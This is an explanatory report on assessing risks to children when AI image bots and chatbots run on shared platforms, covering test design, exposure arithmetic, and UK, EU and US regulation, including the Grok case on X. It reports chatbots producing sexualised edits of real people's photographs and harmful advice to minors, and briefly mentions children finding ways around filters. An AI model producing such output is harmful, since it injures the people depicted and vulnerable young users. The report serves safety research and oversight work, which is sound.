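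4. She accepts, and they start to talk privately.
5. He asks her for a photograph.

The studio can act only at the start, for example by showing her the drawing privately and letting her decide whether to post it. The server's owner can ban the man if somebody reports him. The host platform can warn her about the friend request and filter some of the pictures he sends.

Other sequences depend on the model. A boy might upload a classmate's photograph and ask for a humiliating version. The model could refuse, or the studio could turn off photo uploads.

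In a third case, which is easy to miss, a member sends the bot an image request in which he writes that he wants to die. The filter blocks the request and the bot replies with a standard error message. A test of the model's output would count this as a success, but everyone in the channel can read what he wrote and nobody is responsible for responding. The bot should hide the message from the channel if it can, offer him a helpline and alert a moderator.

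### Testing the accounts and measuring the harm

The studio needs test accounts for a 13-year-old, a 16-year-old, an adult and a user whose age the host has not confirmed, because the host may give each of them different protections. The studio runs the same requests on every surface. A second tester uses a different account to look for the results, since the person who made a picture can't tell what strangers see. The testers also delete pictures, report them and block each other, then check whether copies remain in the gallery.

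*Exposure* depends on both the filter and how quickly moderators act. Suppose the bot makes four harmful pictures a month in the art room. Three members a minute see a new picture during the first half-hour, and one a minute after that. If moderators remove a harmful picture after 40 minutes, it reaches 3 × 30 + 1 × 10 = 100 people, so the monthly exposure is 400. Removing each picture after five minutes would cut that to 4 × 15 = 60, while a stricter filter that halved the number of harmful pictures would cut it only to 200. Faster removal would help more in this room, though the studio could do both and cut exposure to 30.

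*Time to removal* should be measured from when the picture appears, not from when somebody reports it. Review and removal also need separate measurements. In October 2026, Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* described X's first quarterly report to Ofcom on suspected hate and terror content that users had flagged. X was reviewing user reports faster, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal content.

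*Unwanted contact* needs a comparison group, because strangers also message teenagers on servers without any AI. The studio could survey 2,000 teenage members who post pictures and 2,000 who only chat. Suppose 60 of the first group (3.0%) and 36 of the second (1.8%) received an unwanted private message from a stranger in the past month. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.1. The bot might not have caused this difference, because outgoing teenagers may both post more pictures and attract more messages. The studio should therefore compare members who are about equally active.

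### Changes and sign-off

The remix button requires a new assessment because it lets members alter what others have made. In a private copy of the server, one tester turns another's self-portrait into an insulting picture within minutes. The person portrayed can't delete the new version because the software treats it as the remixer's.

Assessors should also repeat the assessment for a new model, a looser filter, a new surface or a changed default. Before xAI added its "Edit Image" button to X, an assessor could have asked what strangers would do with it. UK law already requires platforms to update their assessment of risks to children before making a significant change, according to the Ofcom announcement reproduced in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

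Finally, a named person must approve the launch and have the power to delay it. One of the studio's partners can sign for the bot and the server's owner for the moderation, but neither can sign for private messages, which the host platform controls. They should record private messages as a risk they can't control, then decide whether the launch is still acceptable.

In this case the studio shows each picture first to the person who made it, disconnects the gallery and turns off photo uploads. It also withdraws the bot from servers it can't check and postpones remixing until people can opt out. A teenager can now make a picture without risking a stranger's attention, though choosing to post it in the art room still carries that risk.

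### Judging results for vulnerable users

Age is only one source of vulnerability, and a tester who pictures an average teenager may approve output that would hurt a less fortunate one. Kempermann and colleagues found that health and money advice was rated less safe when the rater knew a vulnerable user's circumstances, and their method can help testers take those circumstances into account. They prepared six questions on each of eight themes, such as debt management, based on what people ask on Reddit. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts.

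GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, and an AI judge scored each answer based on the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of any safeguards. For users of medium vulnerability, health answers scored about one point lower than for a generic user, while financial answers scored about the same. For the least vulnerable users, the generic score was accurate or slightly too low.

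Adding personal details to the questions raised the scores for the most vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. Scores did not differ significantly between the details professionals considered most relevant and those users said they were most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped. The study covered only single questions, so its results may not apply to long conversations or to chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

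The studio could borrow the profiles. A drawing of an extremely thin game character is harmless to most members but may harm a girl recovering from an eating disorder. A reviewer who has her profile is more likely to notice the risk.

Safeguards need the same scrutiny as outputs. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and counted 52 measures to protect young people from AI. Researchers had evaluated only 13 of these. They had built another 14 without evaluating them, designed one, and only proposed the other 24. Many of the evaluations measured technical performance rather than whether anybody was safer. None tested a safeguard after young users had had time to find a way around it, though several studies describe children finding workarounds. The studio should therefore test its filter again a few weeks after launch, when members have had time to share ways around it.

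*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) builds tests from past incidents. Kong took hazard categories from five guides by child safety and psychology organisations, then searched two databases of AI incidents and found 90 relevant to children. A language model wrote 65 harmful requests, five for each of 13 incidents in education, and Kong added 65 harmless ones. Three versions of Llama Guard, a filter that screens chatbot conversations, recognised only 48% to 51% of the harmful requests.

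That result is less bad than it sounds, because more than half of the harmful requests were about cheating or similar dishonesty, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a safety filter should block a request for exam answers. The method is more useful than the score. Kong tested only requests, but the studio could apply the same idea to a surface by restaging the thread in which strangers altered a girl's photograph on X. One test account would post an adult volunteer's photograph, and a second would ask for it to be altered. Kong points out that incident databases favour extreme cases, so these tests should supplement the studio's own list of harms.

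### How outsiders test products

Common Sense Media, whose verdicts on Grok, Meta AI and Sora appear in earlier sections, comes close to assessing the whole product. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers ask the company for information, list every feature that needs testing, and examine defaults and design choices as well as the model. They pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers, where possible on accounts registered to minors with the protections switched on. They often repeat a prompt because a model's answers can vary.

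The organisation then rates each harm by how likely and how bad it would be. A severe harm rates as "High" risk even if it is unlikely and as "Unacceptable" if it is merely infrequent, while a negligible harm never rates above "Low". The organisation does not average its scores, so good homework help can't offset dangerous advice on suicide. It currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. It also judges features more harshly if they reach many young people or if families can't turn them off, both of which depend on the deployment surface.

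Common Sense Media acknowledges that its method depends on its researchers' judgement. Some of its funding comes from companies whose products it rates, though it says these companies have no control over the results. For shared surfaces, the bigger limitation is that the testers mainly talk to the AI. Their tests can show that strangers are able to message a teenager, but not how often strangers do.

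Ofcom's audit of X and Grok started from the platform. On 17 February 2026, Ofcom announced that its researchers would use X, and Grok on X, through Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), last updated in August 2026, explains that the researchers would record how the functions worked and keep interaction with other users to a minimum. The work supports Ofcom's investigation into whether X broke its legal duties over Grok's images.

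Ofcom planned two further studies for 2026 that together cover more of the path a request takes. In one, it looks at what child accounts on X can see. In the other, it sends queries to generative AI models and search tools, without an app in between, to find out whether they return material harmful to children. Ofcom does not describe running the same model on several surfaces, so neither study is a swap test, but a regulator that does both kinds of work could develop one.

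The audit left out Grok's standalone app and website, where testers in January had obtained far more explicit pictures than on X. Ofcom had decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. An assessor free to list every surface would have included the app and website. The notice gives no findings from the audit, and Ofcom says strict rules limit what it can share during an investigation. Those limits are fair to X, but other platforms and researchers can't yet learn from the most relevant official test of an AI tool on a social network.

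### Rules for making pictures and rules for sharing them

Platforms that build their own AI tools are in the best position to assess both halves of the channel. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined what 40 popular social media platforms said about AI-generated content between April and June 2025. They collected 2,518 web pages with a program that searched for terms such as "deepfake", then read the relevant passages.

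| What the platforms described | Number |
|---|---|
| Offering their own AI tools to users | 17 of 40 |
| Controlling what those tools generate | 14 of 17 |
| Setting rules for users who share the results | 10 of 17 |
| Automatically labelling the results when users share them | 9 of 17 |
| Checking safety again when the user posts | 2 of 17 |

Most platforms with AI tools had rules for distribution as well as generation, but many of those rules put the responsibility on the user. Pinterest's terms, for example, made business customers "solely responsible" for deciding whether a picture was suitable to publish. Only LinkedIn and TikTok described a further check at the moment of posting. That check matters because a picture that is acceptable for its maker to view privately may not be suitable for an audience.

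X and Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, were not among the ten platforms with rules for sharing the output of their own tools. About six months later, @Grok began posting sexualised pictures on X in bulk. The study covered published statements, not practice, so a platform may do more or less than it says. It left out Discord and Snapchat, and some of the 40 platforms it covered have probably changed their rules since.

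Developers' system cards can supply a failure rate for the assessment. At the 1.09% rate in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, 100 hostile prompts would cause about 109 exposures in a room where 100 people see each picture, compared with about one in a private app. OpenAI can't do this calculation for servers it doesn't know about, so the integrator has to do it, preferably with a failure rate from its own users' requests, since most users are not trying to break the filter.

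### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the studio runs 300 test sessions and the bot fails in none of them. The result is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be surprisingly high.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, that limit is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). After 300 sessions without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million user sessions.

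| Sessions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But a small test can easily miss a fairly serious problem. If the bot fails once in 1,000 sessions, or 1,000 times in a million, the studio has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 sessions.

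By the same arithmetic, a tester would need 59 detections in a row to be 95% confident that a chatbot meets Common Sense Media's threshold of detecting at least 95% of crisis disclosures.

The sessions must also be independent. If the studio writes 30 prompts and runs each of them ten times, and the bot nearly always treats a given prompt the same way, the studio learns little more from the 300 sessions than it would from 30. The upper limit then rises to nearly 10%. Running more sessions also doesn't help if the testers never think of the request a cruel classmate would make.

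Contact from strangers is even harder to rule out, because the sample is people rather than prompts. If 12 test accounts spend a month on the server and no stranger writes to any of them, the share of similar accounts that would receive a message could still be as high as 22%. Watching the 12 accounts for longer would reveal slower approaches but would not make them more typical of the server's teenagers.

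A small test is much better at finding faults than at proving their absence. If even one picture from a direct message appears in the gallery, testers know that the bot publishes private requests. Faults like this come from the design and happen every time, so two testers can find them in an afternoon. The studio should save its large samples for faults that occur at random, such as a filter that occasionally fails.

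### The ethics of posing as a child

An adult tester with a child's account can see what a child would see without exposing a real child to it. But on a live server, the tester also deceives other users. A lonely 14-year-old might befriend and confide in the tester, and moderators may spend their time protecting someone who doesn't exist. If a predator makes contact, the tester has to decide whether to continue the conversation, and doing so may be a job for the police. Testers may also see disturbing material, and in many countries they can't ask a bot for sexualised pictures of children, because the test would create illegal material if the bot complied.

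Ofcom's early research with fictional personas, including children's accounts, suggests a reasonable compromise. Ofcom allowed basic interactions, such as following or friending another account, only when necessary. The game studio can go further and run nearly all its tests in a closed copy of the server where every member is a tester. It needs the real server only to measure how often strangers make contact, and it would learn more about that from an anonymous survey or the platform's own records than from a handful of decoys.

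Decoys may also be unrealistic. Saha and colleagues describe software for detecting sexual risks that was trained on conversations in which adults posed as minors. It performed poorly on young people's real private conversations on Instagram, presumably because the adults didn't write as teenagers do. A predator might notice the difference too. Asking teenagers to test products would be more realistic, but some people who examined harmful AI output in the reviewed studies reported disgust. Teenagers could more safely check whether a privacy menu makes sense.

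### Who has the data and who can afford the tests

Outside researchers can count the pictures in a public thread but usually can't see how many people viewed them, which accounts belong to minors or who sent a private message afterwards. Kempermann and colleagues had a similar problem, because studying how vulnerable people ask for advice would require access to many real conversations. People can donate their chats, but those who volunteer may not be typical.

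The host platform could release useful totals without revealing anyone's messages. Discord, for example, could publish how many message requests teenagers receive from adults who share only one large server with them, and how many of those requests the teenagers later report. An image bot's integrator could then see whether its server stood out. A platform has little reason to volunteer figures that might embarrass it, so a regulator may have to demand them.

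Testing burdens small developers most. Saha and colleagues found that many safeguards require more human attention than organisations can spare. In one project, people had to review all 180 of its AI-generated books, and in another, staff had to retest the safeguards whenever the underlying model changed. Some organisations replaced live generation with fixed material that a person had checked.

A two-person studio can't run 30,000 test sessions before every update, but it can list its surfaces, fill in the table and trace the main harms in a day or two. In the example, those steps uncovered the gallery, the forgotten test room and the problem with direct messages. Hosts could make the rest of the assessment cheaper by giving integrators test accounts for each age group, and model developers could make their strictest filter the default. The studio can leave out a feature that is too expensive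 to test properly. Turning off photo uploads, for example, is free and removes most of the danger to classmates who never joined the server.

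## What the law requires platforms to assess

The studio in the last section assessed its bot voluntarily, but UK and EU law requires many companies to assess the risks of the services they run. The deployment surface largely determines whether that duty covers an AI tool and which company bears it.

### The same picture on X and in an app

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates search services and user-to-user services. A *user-to-user service* is an online service where users can encounter content that other users made or shared, such as a social network, a forum or a dating app. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), sets out the main duties. Providers must reduce the risk that people use the service for crime, and remove illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, providers must also protect them from some legal material,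 such as posts that encourage self-harm or eating disorders. Services that publish pornography must use effective age checks.

These rules apply to AI only where it fits one of those descriptions. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that AI-generated material that users share on a user-to-user service counts as user-generated content, just like a person's drawing or post. X therefore had legal duties over the altered photographs that appeared in its public threads.

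On 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images of the same kind. The Act does not regulate a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act does regulate a chatbot, it generally does not cover pictures the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot.

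Ofcom's explanation gives roughly the following results for the duties on illegal content and on content harmful to children.

| What the AI produces | Do these duties cover it? |
|---|---|
| A picture that @Grok posts in a thread on X | Yes |
| A picture that someone makes in the standalone Grok app and keeps there | Generally not |
| The same picture after its maker posts it on X | Yes |
| A private reply from My AI that involves no web search | Generally not, although Snapchat is a regulated service |
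| A chatbot's reply based on a search of several websites | Yes |
| The text of a public character on Character.AI | Probably, because one user wrote it and others can find it |

Legal duties can apply to one chatbot answer but not to another in the same conversation. If a 14-year-old asks about extreme fasting and the chatbot searches the web, its answer is search content, and the provider must protect her from harmful material. Those duties generally don't apply when the chatbot answers from what the model learned in training, although the advice may be identical and she may not notice the difference.

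The pornography rules can apply to some private chatbots. In January, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into age checks at Novi, a company that runs an AI companion. In February, it was considering whether to investigate the age checks on xAI's standalone service.

The criminal law applies to the user on both surfaces. Since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, as well as to share one. But police and prosecutors act after someone has made the image, whereas a risk assessment might have led the company to block it.

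### Whether Parliament has closed the gap

Parliament has given ministers the power to close the gap, but they have not yet used it. After the Grok episode, the government promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers subject to the duties on illegal content, as PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* reported. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, but only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit certain serious offences.

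The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service can do so. Regulations could therefore require the provider of standalone Grok to assess the risk of illegal content, as X already must, and could let Ofcom fine the provider if it doesn't.

Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they put forward draft regulations first. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a July policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the government promised to act "swiftly". No draft appears to have followed by early December.

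Regulations under this power would still leave some harmful advice outside the Act, because the power concerns illegal content and criminal offences. My AI's advice to a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol, for example, was bad but probably legal. DSIT points out that the Act already covers most of the chatbots that are popular with children, so their providers have duties over legal but harmful material too. Ministers would need another law to impose those duties on providers of the remaining chatbots.

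The 2026 Act also contains measures that need no such regulations. *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes new offences, for companies as well as individuals, aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or CSAM, and a duty on platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours. Together, these could help victims both where the images are generated and where they are shared. However, if a picture in a busy thread took two days to remove, the victim's classmates would already have seen it.

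### Assessing a change before launch

Providers must review their risk assessments at least once a year. According to Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026), they must update them before any significant change to the service's design or operation. The duty to assess illegal content had applied for nine months when the "Edit Image" button appeared across X in December 2025. A button that lets strangers alter each other's photographs looks like a significant change, but Ofcom has not announced whether X assessed it first.

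In March 2026 Ofcom tried to make this duty easier to enforce. Its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) called for an end to "product testing on children" and told platforms to notify the regulator that they had assessed significant updates before deploying them. MLex's *Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap told to follow UK online safety regime* (2026) names the services as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Roblox, Snapchat and TikTok, and gives a response deadline of 30 April. The duty also applies to X and Discord, which were not on that list.

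On 6 October Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed Instants, a disappearing-content feature on Instagram, before launching it in May (Fox (2026), in *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). This is the first major test of the duty, although it does not involve AI. The investigation covers Meta's assessment of risks to children as well as of illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026). Meta replied that Instants blocks screenshots, resharing and forwarding, and that it had briefed Ofcom before the launch, as Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks* reported. Ofcom still has to decide whether Meta studied the risks properly in advance, however well these safeguards work. The decision should indicate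 how thorough an assessment has to be before a platform adds a chatbot or an image editor.

The duty to assess risk falls on whoever provides the service. When the studio adds its image bot to a server, Discord's own design does not change, so it is doubtful that Discord has to reassess anything. The studio does not provide the chat service. Its website gallery might count as a user-to-user service, but the studio could launch the bot without one. A bot could therefore be added to a server of 20,000 teenagers without any company having a clear duty under the Act to assess it first.

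### What Ofcom found in 104 risk assessments

During 2025 Ofcom collected 104 risk assessments totalling more than 10,000 pages. It had serious concerns about the assessments from 11 platforms, which all then sent revised versions or further information. The law firm Slaughter and May summarised the weaknesses Ofcom reported.

- Many providers did not assess each kind of illegal or harmful content separately.
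- Many did not identify the risks of their own features, such as encrypted messaging.
- Providers explained poorly how their safeguards worked and how they knew that the safeguards were effective.
- They gave too little evidence for their risk ratings, especially the low ones.
- In 69 of the 104 assessments, they did not name the person responsible.

The second weakness is the most serious for AI tools. A provider that describes its service only in general terms is unlikely to notice what happens when a chatbot can reply under a stranger's photograph. Ofcom plans to monitor whether providers assess the risks before they add generative AI to their services.

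According to Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026), Snap's first revision of its risk assessment did not resolve the regulator's concerns. Snap appeared not to have given an overall risk level to every type of priority illegal content, which relates to the offences that the Act treats as most serious. The levels it had assigned might not have reflected how likely the content was to occur on Snapchat. Ofcom offered Snap a last chance to avoid a formal investigation, and Snap reassessed every harm and submitted a new version on 1 December 2025.

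Ofcom saw "significant and meaningful change" and closed the matter on 15 January 2026, but it took no view on whether the new assessment complies with the Act. The revision should still have practical effects, because the risk levels help determine which safety measures a service needs. A company that rates a risk too low may conclude that it does not need the corresponding safeguard.

Ofcom has asked 30 providers to submit their second-year assessments of 43 services by 31 July 2026. Services in the Act's special categories, which Ofcom expects to include some of the most widely used social networks, will later have to publish summaries. For now, outsiders mostly depend on Ofcom's account of what the assessments contain.

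Better risk assessments have not yet led to a measurable improvement for children. At a House of Lords hearing in November, the chair said that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the protections for children took effect (Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026)). Nine months is a short time, and because the finding covers harmful content in general, it doesn't show whether assessments reduce the risks of AI tools.

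### Ofcom's investigation into X

When Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January 2026, it asked whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and the risks to children, and whether X had protected users from each (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026).

Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. X fixed the fault immediately. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It stopped pursuing the duties on children without making findings on them, but reserved the right to return to them.

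The narrower case still covers the worst of the Grok episode, since CSAM and non-consensual intimate images are both illegal. Ofcom also expects to finish it sooner. However, the fault that X fixed was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. Ofcom has therefore not determined whether X adequately considered how a public image bot would affect its teenage users.

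If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It can then fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom hoped to publish another update by the end of the year, but its case page showed no further step as of 2 December.

Nearly 11 months without a provisional finding is a long time for someone whose picture is involved. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026), a lawyer who writes about internet law, quotes Ofcom's explanation that it has to consult, gather sound evidence, respect human rights law and hear the companies' side. Smith considers such delays one of the drawbacks of a system in which a regulator makes and enforces detailed rules.

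The government has proposed changes to the codes of practice, which recommend ways for services to meet their duties. On 16 November, Murray (2026) announced in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom would recommend software to detect previously unidentified abuse images, including new AI fakes. The updated codes also recommend banning users who generate, share or upload child abuse material. Banning the people who prompted @Grok would not have changed what the bot could be prompted to make, but it might have discouraged others in the thread from copying them.

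### Duties on very large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X.

- Article 34 requires a *systemic risk assessment*, a yearly assessment of risks to the public. It covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's wellbeing. The platform must examine the design and use of its service and its "related systems". It must also assess a new function before deployment if the function is likely to have a critical impact on these risks.
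- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Examples include changing a feature's design, strengthening moderation, checking ages and labelling deepfakes.
- Article 42 requires the platform to send its assessment to the authorities, along with a description of its safeguards and the results of a yearly independent audit. It must also publish these reports, though it can leave out confidential information.

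These duties address the deployment surface more directly than a model test does. A platform can't meet them just by showing that its chatbot refuses most harmful requests, because it must also consider how its own design spreads the harmful responses the chatbot does give. But the duties apply only to platforms above the size threshold, so they would not cover the two-person studio.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a case against X under these rules (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is investigating whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and damage to people's physical and mental wellbeing. It is also investigating whether X sent it a special assessment before deploying functions with a critical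 impact. The Commission also extended an older investigation into the systems that choose which posts X recommends.

### Whether Grok is part of X

None of the three yearly reports X has published under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), which previews a forthcoming legal study. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a low risk. X also treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform. That approach overlooks girls who are old enough to have an account and whose photographs other users alter.

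Vergnolle examined the companies' legal and technical links to find out whether X could reasonably have left Grok out, and concluded that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Vergnolle argues that platforms' reports are of little use if platforms can decide which products to include, and asks the Commission to define "related system" clearly.

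The conclusion is convincing for @Grok because the account replied to users on X and X distributed the pictures. Article 34 covers risks from the service and its use, whoever wrote the software, which answers X's possible objection that a separate company developed and ran the chatbot. The Commission also describes Grok's functions as a deployment into X's service, though it has not yet reached a decision.

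It is harder to say whether X must assess the standalone website, because people can use it without visiting X. But the "Edit Image" button took users there from X, so at least that route seems to belong in X's assessment. It is less clear that X must assess what someone does at grok.com with a photograph from elsewhere.

### A ban on the tool

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools under an amendment to its AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM, according to the European Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). It applies to tools regardless of the channel through which they are offered. It can therefore cover a small website that undresses people in photographs, even though such a site has far too few users for the duties on very large platforms and may have no social features.

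The ban does not replace an assessment of the channel, because it would not cover non-sexual humiliating edits or private messages from strangers. It also does not require anyone to look for such problems before launch.

Vergnolle doubts that adding new legal provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. This objection is strong in X's case, where the Commission already had the powers it needed and has still not reached a decision after ten months. It is weaker for standalone tools that the Digital Services Act's risk assessments never covered. The ban will also need vigorous enforcement, and it is too early to judge it after only a few days.

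### Age limits for accounts

Since December 2025, Australia has instead required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. These platforms include Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, X, TikTok and YouTube, according to a *Fact sheet* (2026) on the Australian model from DCMS, the British culture department. Under-16s whom the platforms identify therefore lose access to My AI, @Grok and the Meta AI built into Instagram and Facebook.

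In its initial view in November 2025, eSafety did not treat Discord, Messenger or WhatsApp as subject to Australia's social media age limit. A 14-year-old could therefore lose access to Snapchat's My AI but still join Midjourney's Discord server. She could also install a standalone chatbot, where she would not encounter other users but might get equally bad advice.

The UK plans to follow Australia with its own ban in spring 2027, and the first regulations are due before Parliament by the end of 2026. Smith quotes a minister as saying that the ban would cover user-to-user platforms that are meant for online interaction, let users post material and have "an algorithm". The government does not intend to include WhatsApp or Signal. Whether the ban will cover Discord may depend on what counts as an algorithm.

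Two other British plans are better suited to the risks of shared surfaces. The government wants to stop strangers from contacting under-16s on other services too, including games, and to turn off such contact by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. If the rules cover community servers, a teenager could still make pictures there and talk to people she knows.

DSIT plans to bar under-18s from chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content, and to stop other chatbots from offering them sexual role-play. Chatbots will also have to make children take regular breaks. These rules depend on the chatbot's features, so they should apply both in private apps and on social networks, though the government has yet to publish the detailed definitions.

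All of this depends on knowing which users are children. DSIT cites an Internet Matters survey in which 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check. The most common methods were entering a false date of birth (13% of those aged 9 to 16) and using someone else's account (9%). Stronger checks would make the first method harder but might not stop a teenager from using an account on an older brother's phone.

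### American laws and settlements

The United States has no general equivalent of the British or European duty to assess a platform. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates the chatbot more directly. It applies to "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, whether they run in a separate app or inside a social network. As enacted, it requires operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user to take breaks. The law doesn't require them to assess who else can reach the user.

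More rules may follow. Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In Congress, some bills on children and AI have passed Senate subcommittees but are still far from becoming law, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026) in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*.

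Meta's summer settlement with the states does not cover chatbots, and experts told Huamani and Ortutay that its protections would not transfer easily to AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, gave the example of time limits. A two-hour limit or a night-time ban is easier to justify for a social feed than for a tool that also helps with homework. But when a chatbot is built into Instagram, a limit on the app would also restrict a student's use of the chatbot for homework, unless the student opened it elsewhere.

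### Age checks, bans and outside audits

Ambrose opposes compulsory age checks for all users, bans on chatbots for minors, content restrictions and time limits. The report argues that age checks force companies to collect more personal information from everyone, and that bans cut children off from useful tools without addressing specific dangers. It also criticises lawmakers for leaving "harm" vague and for applying social media rules to chatbots, which work differently. Ambrose does support rules on conversations about suicide, clearer definitions and better parental controls.

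Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead of universal age checks, so adults would not have to prove their age. A parent could mark a phone or computer as a child's when setting it up, and the device would send that signal to apps and websites. Those with age-restricted material would have to look for the signal and block the child from that material.

This could help on community servers. If the law also required hosts to pass the flag on, a bot could keep a child's pictures private without seeing an identity document. But the system is optional, so it would protect only children whose parents are attentive enough to switch it on, and many of the most vulnerable children don't have such parents. The flag would also be missing on a friend's phone.

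Ambrose's objection to bans is strongest for useful private chatbots and weaker for particular features of a shared surface. Blocking strangers' messages to a 14-year-old does not deprive her of homework help or a drawing tool. The platform needs some idea of her age to do this, but it does not have to make every user upload a document. It can apply restrictions by default until users show that they are adults, as Discord does in the UK.

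One argument for outside audits is that companies mostly assess themselves. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), drawing on experience as a co-founder of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, argues that both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, rely mainly on self-assessment. The company defines harmful behaviour, picks the test and publishes the result, and nobody else has to confirm it. In the food industry, by contrast, the law defines what is safe, and public authorities take their own samples.

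Voluntary access for researchers is not a reliable substitute. Belli recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and that in 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics. Auditing chatbots is even harder, because only the user and the company can see a private conversation.

Ambrose's concern for privacy applies to audits. An auditor who needs real conversations may have to read a teenager's account of self-harm. Auditors can answer many questions with test accounts and the company's own totals instead.

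An audit can also fail if the company decides what the auditor looks at. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, but X's three reports left out Grok. Auditors should therefore make their own list of the ways people can reach the AI and check it against the app before they examine any safeguard.

Outside audits deserve priority over a blanket age limit because they can reveal faults that affect vulnerable adults and depicted people, whom an age check does not protect. Age limits still make sense for narrow purposes, such as restricting contact from strangers and sexual role-play. Small services need lighter treatment, because a full audit could cost the two-person studio more than its bot earns. Smith reports complaints that the Online Safety Act already discourages small, low-risk forums. A regulator could spare small services that expense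 by auditing large hosts and requiring them to check what a bot can read, publish and store before letting it join a server with many teenagers.
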